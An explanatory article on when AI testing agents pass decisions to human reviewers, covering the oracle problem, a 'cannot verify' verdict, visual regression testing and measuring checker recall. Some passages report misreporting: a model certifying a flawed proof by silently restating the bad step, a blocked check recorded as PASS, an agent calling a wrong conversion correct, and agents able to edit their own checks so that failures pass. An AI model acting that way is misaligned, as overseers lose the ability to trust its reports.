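# When AI agents should hand a decision to a human reviewer: ambiguous cases, visual checks and escalation thresholds

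## What escalation is and when a check cannot be settled automatically

Escalation means that an AI agent stops an automated decision and hands it to a human reviewer. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own steps and its own use of tools. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the outcome and revises the plan, repeating this until the job is finished or it needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing the receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. An agent that never asks risks acting on a misreading, but asking about every such gap would take away most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

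Software testing is a good place to study this choice because the agent's main output there is verdicts. Suppose a web shop's developers change the site throughout the week, and an agent checks 2,000 changed screenshots, 40 of which show a real defect, such as a price that runs off the edge of the screen. The agent is an automated checker, meaning a program or model that judges whether a result is correct. It has to judge every screenshot, but for some it has no sound way of knowing whether the page is right.

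### The oracle problem

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide every test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, the oracle can confirm the answer only by knowing that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is common knowledge, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

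In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. They define an oracle as a partial function that maps a sequence of test activities (what the tester did and how the system responded) to true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some sequences. When specifications and other sources cannot provide an answer, the remaining source is a human, who may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

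Testers work around the problem with oracles that check something narrower. The shop's agent has an approved earlier screenshot of each page, so it can detect a change but not whether anyone wanted it. A language model can also judge an output directly. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Such oracles work where no specification exists, but their users have less to cite when someone disputes a verdict.

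Checks are even harder to settle automatically when the software has a graphical interface. In *RippleGUItester*, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) examined 97,347 code changes merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 12.2% had introduced a new bug, despite automated tests and code review. In one case, after a developer corrected the web address of the passwords page, the page could open in a small pop-up window instead of the main one. A tester would be unlikely to think of writing a rule against that in advance. Su and colleagues conclude that rule-based oracles are infeasible for such bugs. That is a strong claim to base on a few examples, although the examples are ordinary.

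### Four situations that look alike

An agent that cannot settle a check may be facing any of four quite different difficulties, and the remedy depends on which.

An agent may be unable to settle a check because the request is ambiguous. Suppose a ticket at a web shop asks for a "less prominent" sale banner, and the new screenshot shows the same banner in a paler colour. Whether that satisfies the ticket depends on what its author meant. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer wants a later flight. The agent looked up the reservation and the available flights but never asked what "later" meant, and it booked the wrong one. More searching would not have helped, because only the customer knew the preference. If the shop's designer had left a note about the banner, the agent could have found it. Without one, the agent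 needs help from someone who knows what the ticket meant, and a reviewer who did not write it may be guessing as much as the agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) separates "clarify", which means asking whoever made the request, from "escalate", which means passing the decision to someone accountable for it.

A request can be clear and still lack a fact the agent needs, as when the screenshot shows a jacket at $45 and the agent has no price list. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), agents overlook missing facts more easily than ambiguity because competing readings are visible in the wording, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace. A model can then fill the gap with an assumed value and answer confidently. The agent can often find the fact without asking anyone. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks,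 by where the missing information lay. In 89.1% of steps it was in databases and policies that tools could reach, and in 10.9% it was with the user. Shops and airlines keep good databases, but design work depends more on taste, so the user's share may be larger there.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two apart. The model proposes several readings of what the user wants and, for each one, estimates how likely each possible next action is. Total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts: disagreement between the readings, and the average uncertainty within each reading. Suppose there are two equally likely readings, and each points with certainty to a different action. The total is one bit, all of it from disagreement, so the agent should ask the user. If both readings instead give the same even split between two actions, the total is still one bit, but clarifying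 the user's meaning would not reduce it, so the agent should look up more information. If both parts are small, the agent acts. With a small model, the agent completed only 28.17% of the τ-bench tasks on average, though this was better than the earlier methods in the comparison.

Sometimes the agent knows exactly what evidence it needs but cannot observe it, for example because the page is behind a login, the file is missing, or the test requires a phone the agent does not have. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, where agents test workflows that span phones and payment terminals. There were 80 claims to judge across 40 runs, such as that the phone showed a payment as successful. The reference labels were 27 passes, 2 failures, 44 claims blocked by a device and 7 uncertain, so for nearly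 two thirds of the claims the correct answer was neither pass nor fail. The proportion reflects one company's equipment, but it shows how common the situation can be when testing extends beyond a single computer.

Here more work helps if the agent can get the evidence another way. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of web agents that run into access barriers, grades giving up as right only if the agent could reach no acceptable alternative, such as another copy of the document, and asking as right when only the user can unblock the resource. The agent must not treat absence of evidence as evidence. Song's examples are a system that assumes zero capacity because a facility database timed out, and one that diagnoses "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring data. Song would have the agent record whether each lookup returned a value, found nothing, failed, or returned something out of date,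 and never turn a failed lookup into a zero.

The last difficulty is that a checker can misjudge evidence that is in plain view. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *GUITAR-Bench* that agents often reach the defective screen but fail to recognise that the outcome is wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a model was given a single file containing a mathematical proof with one defective step and asked to sign it off. The runs that certified the proof restated the defective step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change, and declared that every step had a justification, although the defective one had none. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

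When an agent misjudges a screenshot without detecting the error, having the same agent check again is a weak remedy. A second screenshot can help if the first was faulty, for example because the page hadn't finished loading. Rechecking does little if the model's reading of the image is biased toward the expected result. A person can often do better, but the agent won't request a review because it hasn't detected a problem. These cases need a trigger for escalation that doesn't depend on the agent detecting that it is stuck.

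### Two errors and a third verdict

A checker can miss a defect, letting a real fault through, or raise a false alarm, flagging a correct result as faulty. In the web shop, a missed defect costs $400 once it ships, and a false alarm that blocks a good change costs $40.

RippleGUItester, a tool that Su and colleagues built, compares an application's screens before and after a code change. Of its 319 bug reports, 148 were real and 171 were false alarms. When tested on 46 known Firefox bugs, it found 13 and missed 33. It ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since been superseded, so the causes of its errors matter more than the totals. Unstable layouts and screenshots taken too early caused 45.6% of the false alarms, the model's misreadings caused 27.5%, and changes that the developers had intended caused 9.9%. The tool missed 20 bugs because it never tried the steps that trigger them,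 and the other 13 because it tried the steps but did not carry them out properly. None of the misses came from misreading a screen. The evidence never appeared on screen, so a plain list of bugs found does not distinguish these cases from pages that work.

The remedy is a third verdict beside pass and fail, "cannot verify", for checks that the checker could not carry out. A system with only two verdicts has to record these cases as one or the other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that marks each criterion as met or unmet and counts any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out as unmet. That is prudent if the verdict serves as a reward in training, but anyone reading the results later will count some unfinished checks as faults. Ant Group's records contain a case that was recorded as a pass instead. A test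 required a final screenshot with a visible QR code. The screenshot showed a menu with no QR code, but the recorded result was "screenshot succeeded" and the status was PASS. The same record also held an original status of BLOCKED and a request for review, which anyone who opened it could see.

Several agents voting together can still settle a question without enough evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes agents that must answer YES or NO to every question, whatever the quality of the evidence. A two-to-one split goes to a person, but a unanimous answer settles the question automatically, so three agents that all lack the same document can agree without a person reviewing their answer. The paper identifies the forced choice as a direct contributor to several kinds of error and proposes letting agents abstain.

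Suppose 100 of the 2,000 pages fail to load for the agent and, at the usual defect rate, two of them are bad and 98 are good. At the shop's prices, passing them all would ship two defects and cost $800. Failing them all would block 98 good changes and cost $3,920. A review costs $4, so sending all 100 to a person who can open them would cost $400.

Older testing standards already include a third verdict besides pass and fail. W3C's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a vocabulary for test results from the web's standards body, calls it "cannot tell" and separates it from "inapplicable" and "untested". The schema notes that this verdict usually arises when an automated test needs human judgement. ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a code library from the European telecoms standards body, returns "inconclusive" for a timeout and "fail" for an error. A tool that reports another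 tool's results can lose this distinction. Deque's *Needs Review vs Incomplete* explains that the accessibility checker axe-core puts items it cannot decide with certainty in a separate "needs review" group. A user complained on GitHub that pa11y, another testing tool that runs axe, was reporting those items as errors.

A checker can also return a third verdict too often. Liu and colleagues point out that a checker which never returns a pass is trivially safe, so they measure how many true passes it recognises as well as how many false ones it issues. *Bounded Loops* (2026) is stricter and allows its INCAPACITY verdict only when the call to the checker is malformed or a file from a fixed reference set is absent or unreadable. An empty file from the agent under inspection does not qualify, because "there was nothing to check" is already an answer. This strictness is justified, because otherwise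 an agent could avoid rejection by submitting nothing. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure under safety rules, but under quality rules excludes it from the pass rate and reports it separately. That separate figure needs watching, because excluding hard cases raises the pass rate.

### What the web shop pays at the extremes

Without an automated checker, the shop could have a person review every screenshot, which would cost 2,000 × $4, or $8,000 a week, and take 100 hours at three minutes each. It could also ship everything unchecked, which would take no review time but let all 40 defects through, at a cost of 40 × $400, or $16,000 a week.

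Full review therefore costs half as much as shipping unchecked, on the generous assumption that reviewers catch every defect and never block a good change. Which option is cheaper depends on how common defects are. With 10 a week instead of 40, shipping unchecked would cost $4,000 and full review would still cost $8,000. Even with 40, $7,840 of the $8,000 pays people to confirm that 1,960 good pages are good. Reviewing only the 40 defective pages would cost $160, if something could identify them.

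## Sorting checks: what a machine can settle and what needs a person

Many of the web shop's checks don't require an estimate of the agent's confidence. For example, a program can add up the figures on a checkout page and compare the sum with the printed total. A person makes other decisions, such as whether the shop should start charging for delivery, however confident the agent is. A confidence threshold makes sense only for the remaining checks.

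### Four questions before any threshold

1. Can the agent observe the result? If a payment confirmation appears only on a customer's phone, the agent looks for other evidence, such as the payment provider's record. If it finds none, it returns "cannot verify" and passes the case to someone who can look.
2. Is there a written rule for correctness? The rule has to be exact enough for a program to apply. One way to find out is to ask whether two strangers would reach the same verdict from the text alone. "The total equals goods plus delivery plus tax" passes that test, and "the page should feel calm" fails it.
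3. Can someone undo the action that follows? The shop can lift a wrongly blocked release within minutes. Nobody can recall an email that has gone to 50,000 customers.
4. Does the decision belong to someone else? A price, a legal notice or a refund has an owner, and an agent can know the right answer without having the right to act on it.

An agent can reach a sound verdict when it can observe the relevant facts and apply a written rule, but whether it may act on that verdict depends on whether the action can be undone and whether it has the authority. For example, an agent might establish from the payment log that the shop charged a customer twice, but it should not issue the refund if only the accounts team can do that. It can send the team its finding with the log attached, which takes them less time to deal with than an open question.

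An agent can settle a check alone if it can see the result, has a rule to apply, and takes only reversible actions that it is authorized to take. A person makes the decision when the agent cannot see the result, nobody could undo the action, or the decision belongs to someone else. In the remaining checks, the agent can see the page and may act on its verdict, but has no rule to apply. A typical example is "Does this page look right?" The agent can form an opinion, and its doubt score should determine whether a person also looks.

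When the shop sets up the agent, it can decide once for each type of action whether the action can be undone and whether the agent has the authority to take it. The agent has to check on every run whether it can see the result, because that varies.

### Turning a visual check into a rule

A program can do many of the checks that people call visual. A browser lays out a page by computing a rectangle for each element, and a test program can read those rectangles. On a phone screen 390 pixels wide, a price that starts at pixel 310 and is 96 pixels wide ends at pixel 406, so its last 16 pixels are off the screen. The program can find this defect on every page of an online shop by comparing the price's right edge with the screen width. Similar arithmetic finds overlapping elements and buttons too small for a thumb.

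Contrast between text and background can also be measured. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities, define it as (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. On a white background, grey text with the colour code #767676 scores 4.54 and passes, while the next lighter grey, #777777, scores 4.48 and fails. No reviewer could see the difference, so a machine can do this check more accurately than a person.

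A test can prevent other differences by keeping the page's environment the same on every run. It can set the browser's clock to a fixed date so that "delivery by Thursday" doesn't change, supply its own fonts so that letters keep their widths, and pause animations so that each screenshot shows the same moment. None of this establishes that a page is correct, but it keeps meaningless changes away from reviewers. A team can also mask an area that always changes, such as a rotating advertisement, but the test will then miss any defect there.

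Rules about position can check only the elements listed in the page's structure. Macklon and Bezemer (2025), in *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs*, studied the canvas, a part of a web page where a program draws games, charts or product viewers as a single picture. The browser keeps no list of the objects in that picture, but some drawing frameworks do, with each object's position, size and opacity. Macklon and Bezemer altered the last drawing step in 20 applications with such lists, making objects vanish, shrink, fade or acquire streaks without changing the lists. A rule that checked only the lists would have passed all 80 defective screenshots. Ordinary pages have a milder version of this problem, since a price can be at the right coordinates but hidden under a cookie banner.

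Rules also miss failures that nobody foresaw, such as the Firefox passwords page that opened in a pop-up. Running the rules therefore doesn't settle whether a page looks right or whether someone wanted it to change.

### Visual regression testing, step by step

A visual regression test compares each page with an approved earlier version of itself, so it catches changes that nobody wrote a rule against. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine, which has five steps.

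1. Render. The test opens the page in a controlled browser, usually one that runs without a visible window.
2. Capture. It saves a screenshot.
3. Compare. A program sets the new screenshot against the baseline and produces a difference image, with the changed areas highlighted. A pixel comparison looks at the colour at each point. A perceptual comparison gives less weight to differences that a human eye would hardly notice.
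4. Review. A developer looks at the highlighted areas and decides whether the change was intentional.
5. Approve or repair. If it was, the new screenshot becomes the baseline. If not, the developer fixes the fault before the change goes in.

The comparison step usually includes some cleanup of the raw differences. RippleGUItester, the tool from Su and colleagues, discards pixel differences below a set threshold and thickens the remaining spots until neighbouring ones join. It then draws a numbered box around each connected region, which reduces thousands of changed pixels to a short list of places to look.

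A mistaken approval affects later tests. If a reviewer approves a checkout page with the delivery charge missing, that page becomes the baseline. The test then passes pages without the charge and flags the first page that shows it correctly. Because a baseline is just what somebody last accepted, it is weaker evidence than a written rule.

### What the difference image leaves out

Comparing screenshots from before and after a change doesn't show whether the change was intended. If a shop's "Buy now" button turns from green to grey, a designer may have chosen grey, or a stray line in a stylesheet may have overwritten the green. Both cases produce the same pair of screenshots, so a program that receives only the images has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong in one, however accurately it compares them. The intended colour is recorded in a ticket or known to someone who can be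 asked.

Pixel comparison also cannot separate trivial changes from serious ones. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make one change at a time to synthetic web pages, and human checkers kept 9,906 valid pairs of screenshots. Thirty kinds of change counted as meaningful, such as a removed button or a new price, and seven counted as noise, such as a small shift, a slightly heavier font or an updated username. On the test pairs, plain pixel comparison flagged every change of either kind. A version that tolerated small differences and smoothed letter edges left 6.72% of the noise unflagged, but it also missed about 2% of the meaningful changes.

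Zhang and colleagues trained systems to describe changes in words, and the four they compared with pixel methods did far better. These four ignored between 86% and 97% of the noise and still reported at least 93% of the meaningful changes. But they had trained on the same kind of page they were tested on, with one change per pair and none of the moving elements of a real shop's pages.

The benchmark's labels also depend on a judgement that a shop might not share. A small colour adjustment counts as noise, even though changing a grey by one shade is enough to fail the contrast rule. A new price counts as meaningful whether or not the shop meant to change it. With a caption stating that the price went from $45 to $54, the reviewer doesn't have to look for the difference, but someone still has to know which price is right.

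### Unstable rendering and flaky tests

Some differences don't come from the shop's code. Two machines can smooth the edges of letters differently or place an element a fraction of a pixel apart. The test may also take the screenshot before a picture has loaded. Testers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the code.

Differences between machines are common enough to plan for. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of 116 popular projects ten times on each combination of three operating systems and three versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 65 projects the outcome depended on the operating system, the Node.js version or the browser. That figure overstates the problem for screenshots, because 39 of those projects had failures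 in their setup, such as their software dependencies. Individual tests changed their result in 28 projects, which had 1,355 such tests in total.

A shop avoids much of this by taking the baseline and the new screenshot in the same browser on the same kind of machine. *XBIDetective* (2025) describes a tool for finding pages that look different in different browsers. When its developers compared two versions of Firefox instead, they had fewer false alarms and fewer misses, and they could compare 998 sets of screenshots, against 818 in the cross-browser test. Pop-ups such as cookie notices still caused false alarms, because the tool closes the common types automatically but some stay open.

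Timing is harder to fix than the choice of machine. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 235 flaky interface tests in 62 open-source projects. The most common cause was a test not waiting properly for something still in progress. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) describes a phone app test that tapped an item while the screen was still sliding into place, and the app dropped the tap without any error. The developers replaced the single tap with a limited number of retries, depending on what the screen showed.

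That repair is standard and makes the test dependable, but it can hide a fault, because a customer who taps during the animation may lose the tap too. Rerunning a failed test until it passes can also hide a fault. If five runs of a checkout test give three passes and two failures, the agent has not observed a stable result, and the honest verdict is "cannot verify", with all five outcomes attached. Hashemi and colleagues built a tool that takes a similar approach. It skips tests that are known to fail in a particular environment so the rest of the run can continue. It also reports which tests it skipped, which matters because a reviewer could otherwise assume they passed.

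### What developers do with flagged differences

Watanabe and colleagues studied what happens after a visual test flags something. They compared 307 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues discuss before accepting them) that had visual test results with 299 that contained images but no such results. All came from 103 projects that use the visual testing service Chromatic. Developers accepted 91.9% of the pull requests with visual test results and 86.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepted pull requests with visual test results took a median of 4.5 days to resolve and received a median of ten comments, compared with 1.2 days and one comment for accepted pull requests without them.

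These figures show a correlation, and the changes with visual test results were also larger, with a median of seven changed files against four and 129.5 added lines against 52. Large changes take longer to review with or without a visual test, and Watanabe and colleagues point out that separating the two effects would require comparing changes of similar size. Their sampling also widens the gap, because they searched for links to Chromatic results and excluded bot comments, which favours changes whose visual results people were already discussing. A team that accepts most visual differences without discussion is therefore unlikely to see its releases take 3.8 times as long.

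The topics of the discussions are more useful for sorting. Watanabe and colleagues classified 189 issues, some in more than one category. The most common was layout (75 issues, 39.7%), mostly elements that had moved. Next was appearance (52), such as boxes that changed size or disappeared, followed by colour (28), text (18), components in the wrong state (13), problems with the test itself (12) and images (8). In five cases, the test flagged a difference but developers could see little or none.

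Rules could have settled some of these cases. One page displayed "undefined" because a variable was never set, and a program can search every page for that word. In seven cases text had disappeared, which a program could catch by checking each page against a list of required text. A person would need to judge the 42 shifted layouts, because an element may move by accident or by design.

The author of the change under review may not be the right person to ask. In one case, the test flagged an unintended colour change that came from an earlier pull request. That pull request had modified seemingly unrelated files, with no discussion of the visual result. The author of the later change could confirm that the new colour was unintended and still not know what it should be.

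In another case the baseline was wrong. A developer working on the Guardian newspaper's website reviewed a flagged difference and concluded that the left column in the approved screenshot had become too wide by accident. The new screenshot showed the correct grid. A checker that assumed the baseline was right would have blocked the repair. The discussion also produced a guideline that long section titles should wrap onto another line rather than break the grid. A program can test every later page against that guideline, so the question no longer needs a person's judgement.

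### Giving the checker the purpose of the change

If the images don't show what a change was meant to do, a checker might get that from the developers' descriptions. For each code change, RippleGUItester reads the description and any issue the change resolves, writes up to seven test scenarios, and runs them on both versions of the program. A language model then compares each difference between the versions with the change's stated purpose and treats anything outside that purpose as a possible bug.

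Su and colleagues applied the tool to 111 code changes in four desktop programs, including Firefox. It reported 26 previously unknown bugs that were still present in the latest versions. The developers fixed 16 and confirmed two more, and six were still under discussion. They marked the remaining two as intended behaviour, so even when the purpose of a change was written down, its developers sometimes had to judge whether a difference was intended.

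Testing cost an average of $5.99 and took 54.8 minutes per code change. The total for all 111 changes was about $665, or roughly $26 for each of the 26 bugs. Having a person review the tool's 319 reports would cost $1,276 at the web shop's price of $4 per review, nearly twice as much as the testing. A bug report with steps to reproduce probably takes longer to check than a screenshot, so the actual review cost would be higher.

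The 171 false alarms among the reports had these causes:

| Cause of the false alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| Screenshot taken too early, or slow rendering | 39 |
| Layout that varies from run to run | 39 |
| Model misread the screen or saw something that was not there | 38 |
| Change that the developers had intended | 17 |
| Tool missed an element or failed to carry out a step | 15 |
| Replayed clicks landed in the wrong place because the layout had moved | 11 |
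| Model assumed an action that never took place | 6 |
| Model objected to normal behaviour | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Unsteady screens and failed clicks account for 104 of the 171 false alarms, or 61%. These are engineering faults, and reviewing them would waste a person's time. Su and colleagues suggest repeating the same steps and discarding differences that do not recur. Only 17 false alarms came from intended changes. This suggests that a written purpose settles many questions of intent, although the study included no comparison run without one.

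The tool's own markings caused some of the misreadings. In one case, a developer had deliberately moved an "Apply" button. The tool drew a box around the button's now-empty old position, and the model reported a blank button. The shop's agent could make the same mistake with any highlighted screenshot, so it should keep a clean copy beside the marked one.

The descriptions have to exist and be specific. A ticket that reads "update checkout styles" would fit almost any difference on the page. A description that vague helps the agent little more than having none, so a person has to decide whether the difference was intended.

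### Decisions that go to a person whatever the confidence

An agent's confidence is an estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right, and for some decisions that estimate is insufficient or irrelevant.

Actions that nobody can undo are the clearest example. A strict enough threshold would work for them if the shop knew both how much harm a mistake would do and how often the agent makes one, but for rare and drastic actions it usually knows neither. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 deletions of customer records, the shop would need about 30,000 deletions in a row without an error. Few shops will ever have that evidence, so a person should approve the action each time, typically through a permission prompt.

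Other decisions belong to particular people because of their roles. The finance team decides who gets a refund, the lawyers decide the wording of the cancellation notice, and whoever is responsible for a page decides whether to release it with a known defect. The agent may well predict their choices correctly, but it still isn't accountable for the results.

A person should also decide any change to the standards the agent judges by, such as widening a tolerance, masking an area, deleting a test or approving a baseline for an unexplained change. An agent that can make these changes itself can turn any failure into a pass. One approval can cover many screenshots. If a ticket calls for blue buttons throughout, the designer approves the new look once, and the agent updates the baseline wherever nothing else has changed. A new page has no baseline, so a person has to check its first screenshot.

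Finally, a law may reserve a decision for people. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, does this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

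For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

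None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the start of Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

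A screenshot checker for a web shop is unlikely to fall under these rules. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that tests the screens of an infusion pump could fall under them.

### A checkout page, sorted

The table applies the four questions to the web shop's checkout page. "Doubt score" marks the checks that the agent itself judges and sends to a reviewer only when its doubt is high enough.

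| Check or decision | Can the agent see it? | Is there a written rule? | Can someone undo it, and whose decision is it? | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total equals goods plus delivery plus tax | Yes | Yes, arithmetic | Reversible; agent's | Machine |
| "Pay" button lies fully on the screen with nothing over it | Yes | Yes, coordinates and layering | Reversible; agent's | Machine |
| Text contrast is at least 4.5 | Yes, on a plain background | Yes, the contrast formula | Reversible; agent's | Machine |
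| Delivery date is correct | Yes, with a fixed clock | Yes, the delivery timetable | Reversible; agent's | Machine |
| "Pay" button turned grey, as the ticket asks | Yes | Partly, the ticket's wording | Reversible; agent's | Doubt score |
| Page looks crowded on a small phone | Yes | No | Reversible; agent's | Doubt score |
| "Pay" button turned grey and no ticket mentions it | Yes | No | Reversible; designer's | Designer |
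| Bank's confirmation appears on the customer's phone | No | Yes | Reversible; agent's | "Cannot verify", then a tester with a phone |
| First baseline for a new payment page | Yes | No | Reversible, but later checks depend on it; page owner's | Page owner |
| New wording in the cancellation notice | Yes | Only for the old wording | Hard to undo once customers rely on it; lawyers' | Lawyer |
| Charging a real customer's card as a test | Yes | Yes | A refund does not undo everything; finance team's | Finance team |

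## Measuring how often an automated checker is wrong

The web shop cannot tell from its weekly results how good its checker is. If the agent flags 25 screenshots and reviewers confirm 20, the shop knows about five false alarms, but not how many defects went out on pages that passed. Customers will report only some of those. To count the misses, the shop needs pages for which it already knows the right answer, and the usual way to get them is to add faults on purpose, which testers call seeded defects.

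Recall is the share of real defects that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its reports that describe real defects. RippleGUItester, the tool from Su and colleagues, had a recall of 28% on known Firefox bugs and a precision of 46% when it looked for unknown ones. The false alarm rate is the share of correct pages that the checker flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of reports that are wrong, which also depends on how common defects are. Suppose a checker finds every defect and flags 50 of 1,000 correct pages, a false alarm rate of 5%. Its precision is 9% (5 of 55 reports) if the batch also has five defective pages, and 91% (500 of 550) if it has 500.

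### Building the test set

A seeded defect should go in the page's code, so that the browser draws it as it would draw a real one. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for phone screens. The program changes one element of a clean page, for instance by giving one button sharp corners when the others are round, then renders the page again and records the changed element's position. It discards any copy in which the change isn't visible on the first screen.

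Seeds still need checking. One member of the ScreenProof team went through 481 test items by hand and found 85 with the wrong label. In each case, either a page labelled clean had a fault, or the seeded change was invisible or looked fine. Removing these items barely changed the study's scores, but the effect could be larger in a small test. If 17 of 95 seeds make no visible difference, a perfect checker scores 82%.

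The set also needs clean pages, including some with harmless changes. Sun and colleagues make these by changing every similar element in the same way, so the page stays consistent. At the web shop, a seeded defect might square off the corners of one "Buy" button, while the harmless version squares off all of them, as a ticket asks. A checker that reacts to any change will flag both.

The run should be blind. The agent should get the seeded pages in an ordinary batch, with neutral file names and its usual instructions. If the prompt asks it to find the defect, it will probably report more than usual. Whoever scores the reports should also read them, because a checker can flag a faulty page for the wrong reason. Macklon and Bezemer counted such a flag as a false alarm.

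Their study of canvas applications used a method simple enough for a software team to copy, with one clean screenshot of each application and four containing different kinds of seeded fault. When given a clean screenshot for comparison, GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, passed 95% to 100% of the clean ones but caught an average of only 14% to 33% of the faulty ones, depending on the kind of fault. Testing it only on clean screenshots would not have revealed how many faults it missed.

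Results by type matter because overall recall depends on the mix of seeded errors. Suppose a checker finds 90% of broken images and 20% of wrong prices. Its recall is 76% on a set of 80 broken images and 20 wrong prices, but 34% on a set of 20 broken images and 80 wrong prices. The shop's bug tracker is the best guide to the right mix.

### How many seeds are enough

A recall figure from a limited number of seeds comes with a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it. If a checker finds a share p of n seeded defects, the 95% interval is

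(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a checker finds 69 of 95 seeded defects, its recall is 72.6%, with a confidence interval from about 63% to 81%. At nearly the same recall, the interval would run from 57% to 84% with 40 seeded defects (29 found), and from 68% to 77% with 400. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many seeded defects.

The test also needs enough clean pages to measure false alarms. If a checker passes all 20 clean pages in a test, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the shop needs to test about 60 clean pages and get no false alarms.

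The formula accounts only for chance in which defects were included in the test, but the same agent's score can also vary between runs. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, four times on the same 95 defects, and its recall was 18.9%, 24.2%, 31.6% and 24.2%. In the first run it scored well below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but over four runs it had the higher average.

### GUITAR-Bench: 95 defects in 20 web applications

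Those runs come from GUITAR-Bench, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 to measure how well agents test an application when nobody tells them what to test. Its 20 web applications include ten open-source projects and ten imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion.

To keep the seeded defects realistic, Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 open-source projects. They used a language model to condense a sample of these fixes into 26 patterns, such as a button that does nothing when clicked. A model then wrote the patterns into the applications' code and described each defect's symptom and the clicks that should produce it. A program replayed those clicks on a clean copy and a defective copy, and the defect was kept only if the symptom appeared in the defective copy. Two people then tried each of 103 defects by hand. They agreed on 85%, another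 annotator settled the rest, and 95 defects passed.

The agents saw only screenshots, not the page's structure, and could take up to 300 actions per application. Recall ranged from 6.3% for Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo to 72.6% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5.

| Defects | Found by the best agent | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display (wrong content or layout) | 33 of 39 | 84.6% | 70% to 93% |
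| Interaction (an action has the wrong result) | 36 of 56 | 64.3% | 51% to 76% |
| All | 69 of 95 | 72.6% | 63% to 81% |

Eight of the interaction defects are delayed, meaning that everything looks right after the action and the fault appears only on another screen. In one, a user creates a storage folder and sees it in the list, but the activity log on the dashboard shows a different name. The best agent found four of the eight, and every other agent found fewer. With so few cases, the best agent's true recall on delayed defects could be anywhere from 22% to 78%.

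The best agent brought the locations of 90 of the 95 defects (94.7%) onto its screen but still missed 26 defects (27.4%). The rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that five of the missed defects never came into view, about 11 needed an action that the agent did not take, and about ten showed a symptom that the agent did not report. One agent in the study tested a Roman numeral converter by entering 421. It got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter worked normally.

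Extending the run from 300 to 500 actions raised the best agent's recall by only 3.2 percentage points. Defects three or more clicks deep were no harder for it to find than those near the entry page.

The software around the model, which developers call the harness, made a larger difference. It handles such things as the model's memory, planning and tools. In a simple harness that supplied the last three screenshots, some notes and a list of visited pages, Opus 5.5 found 42.1% of the defects, compared with 72.6% in Claude Code. But when Wang and colleagues moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from the simple harness to Claude Code, the share it found fell from 27.4% to 24.2%. The shop therefore has to measure the whole system it intends to run, and measure it again after changing the model or the harness.

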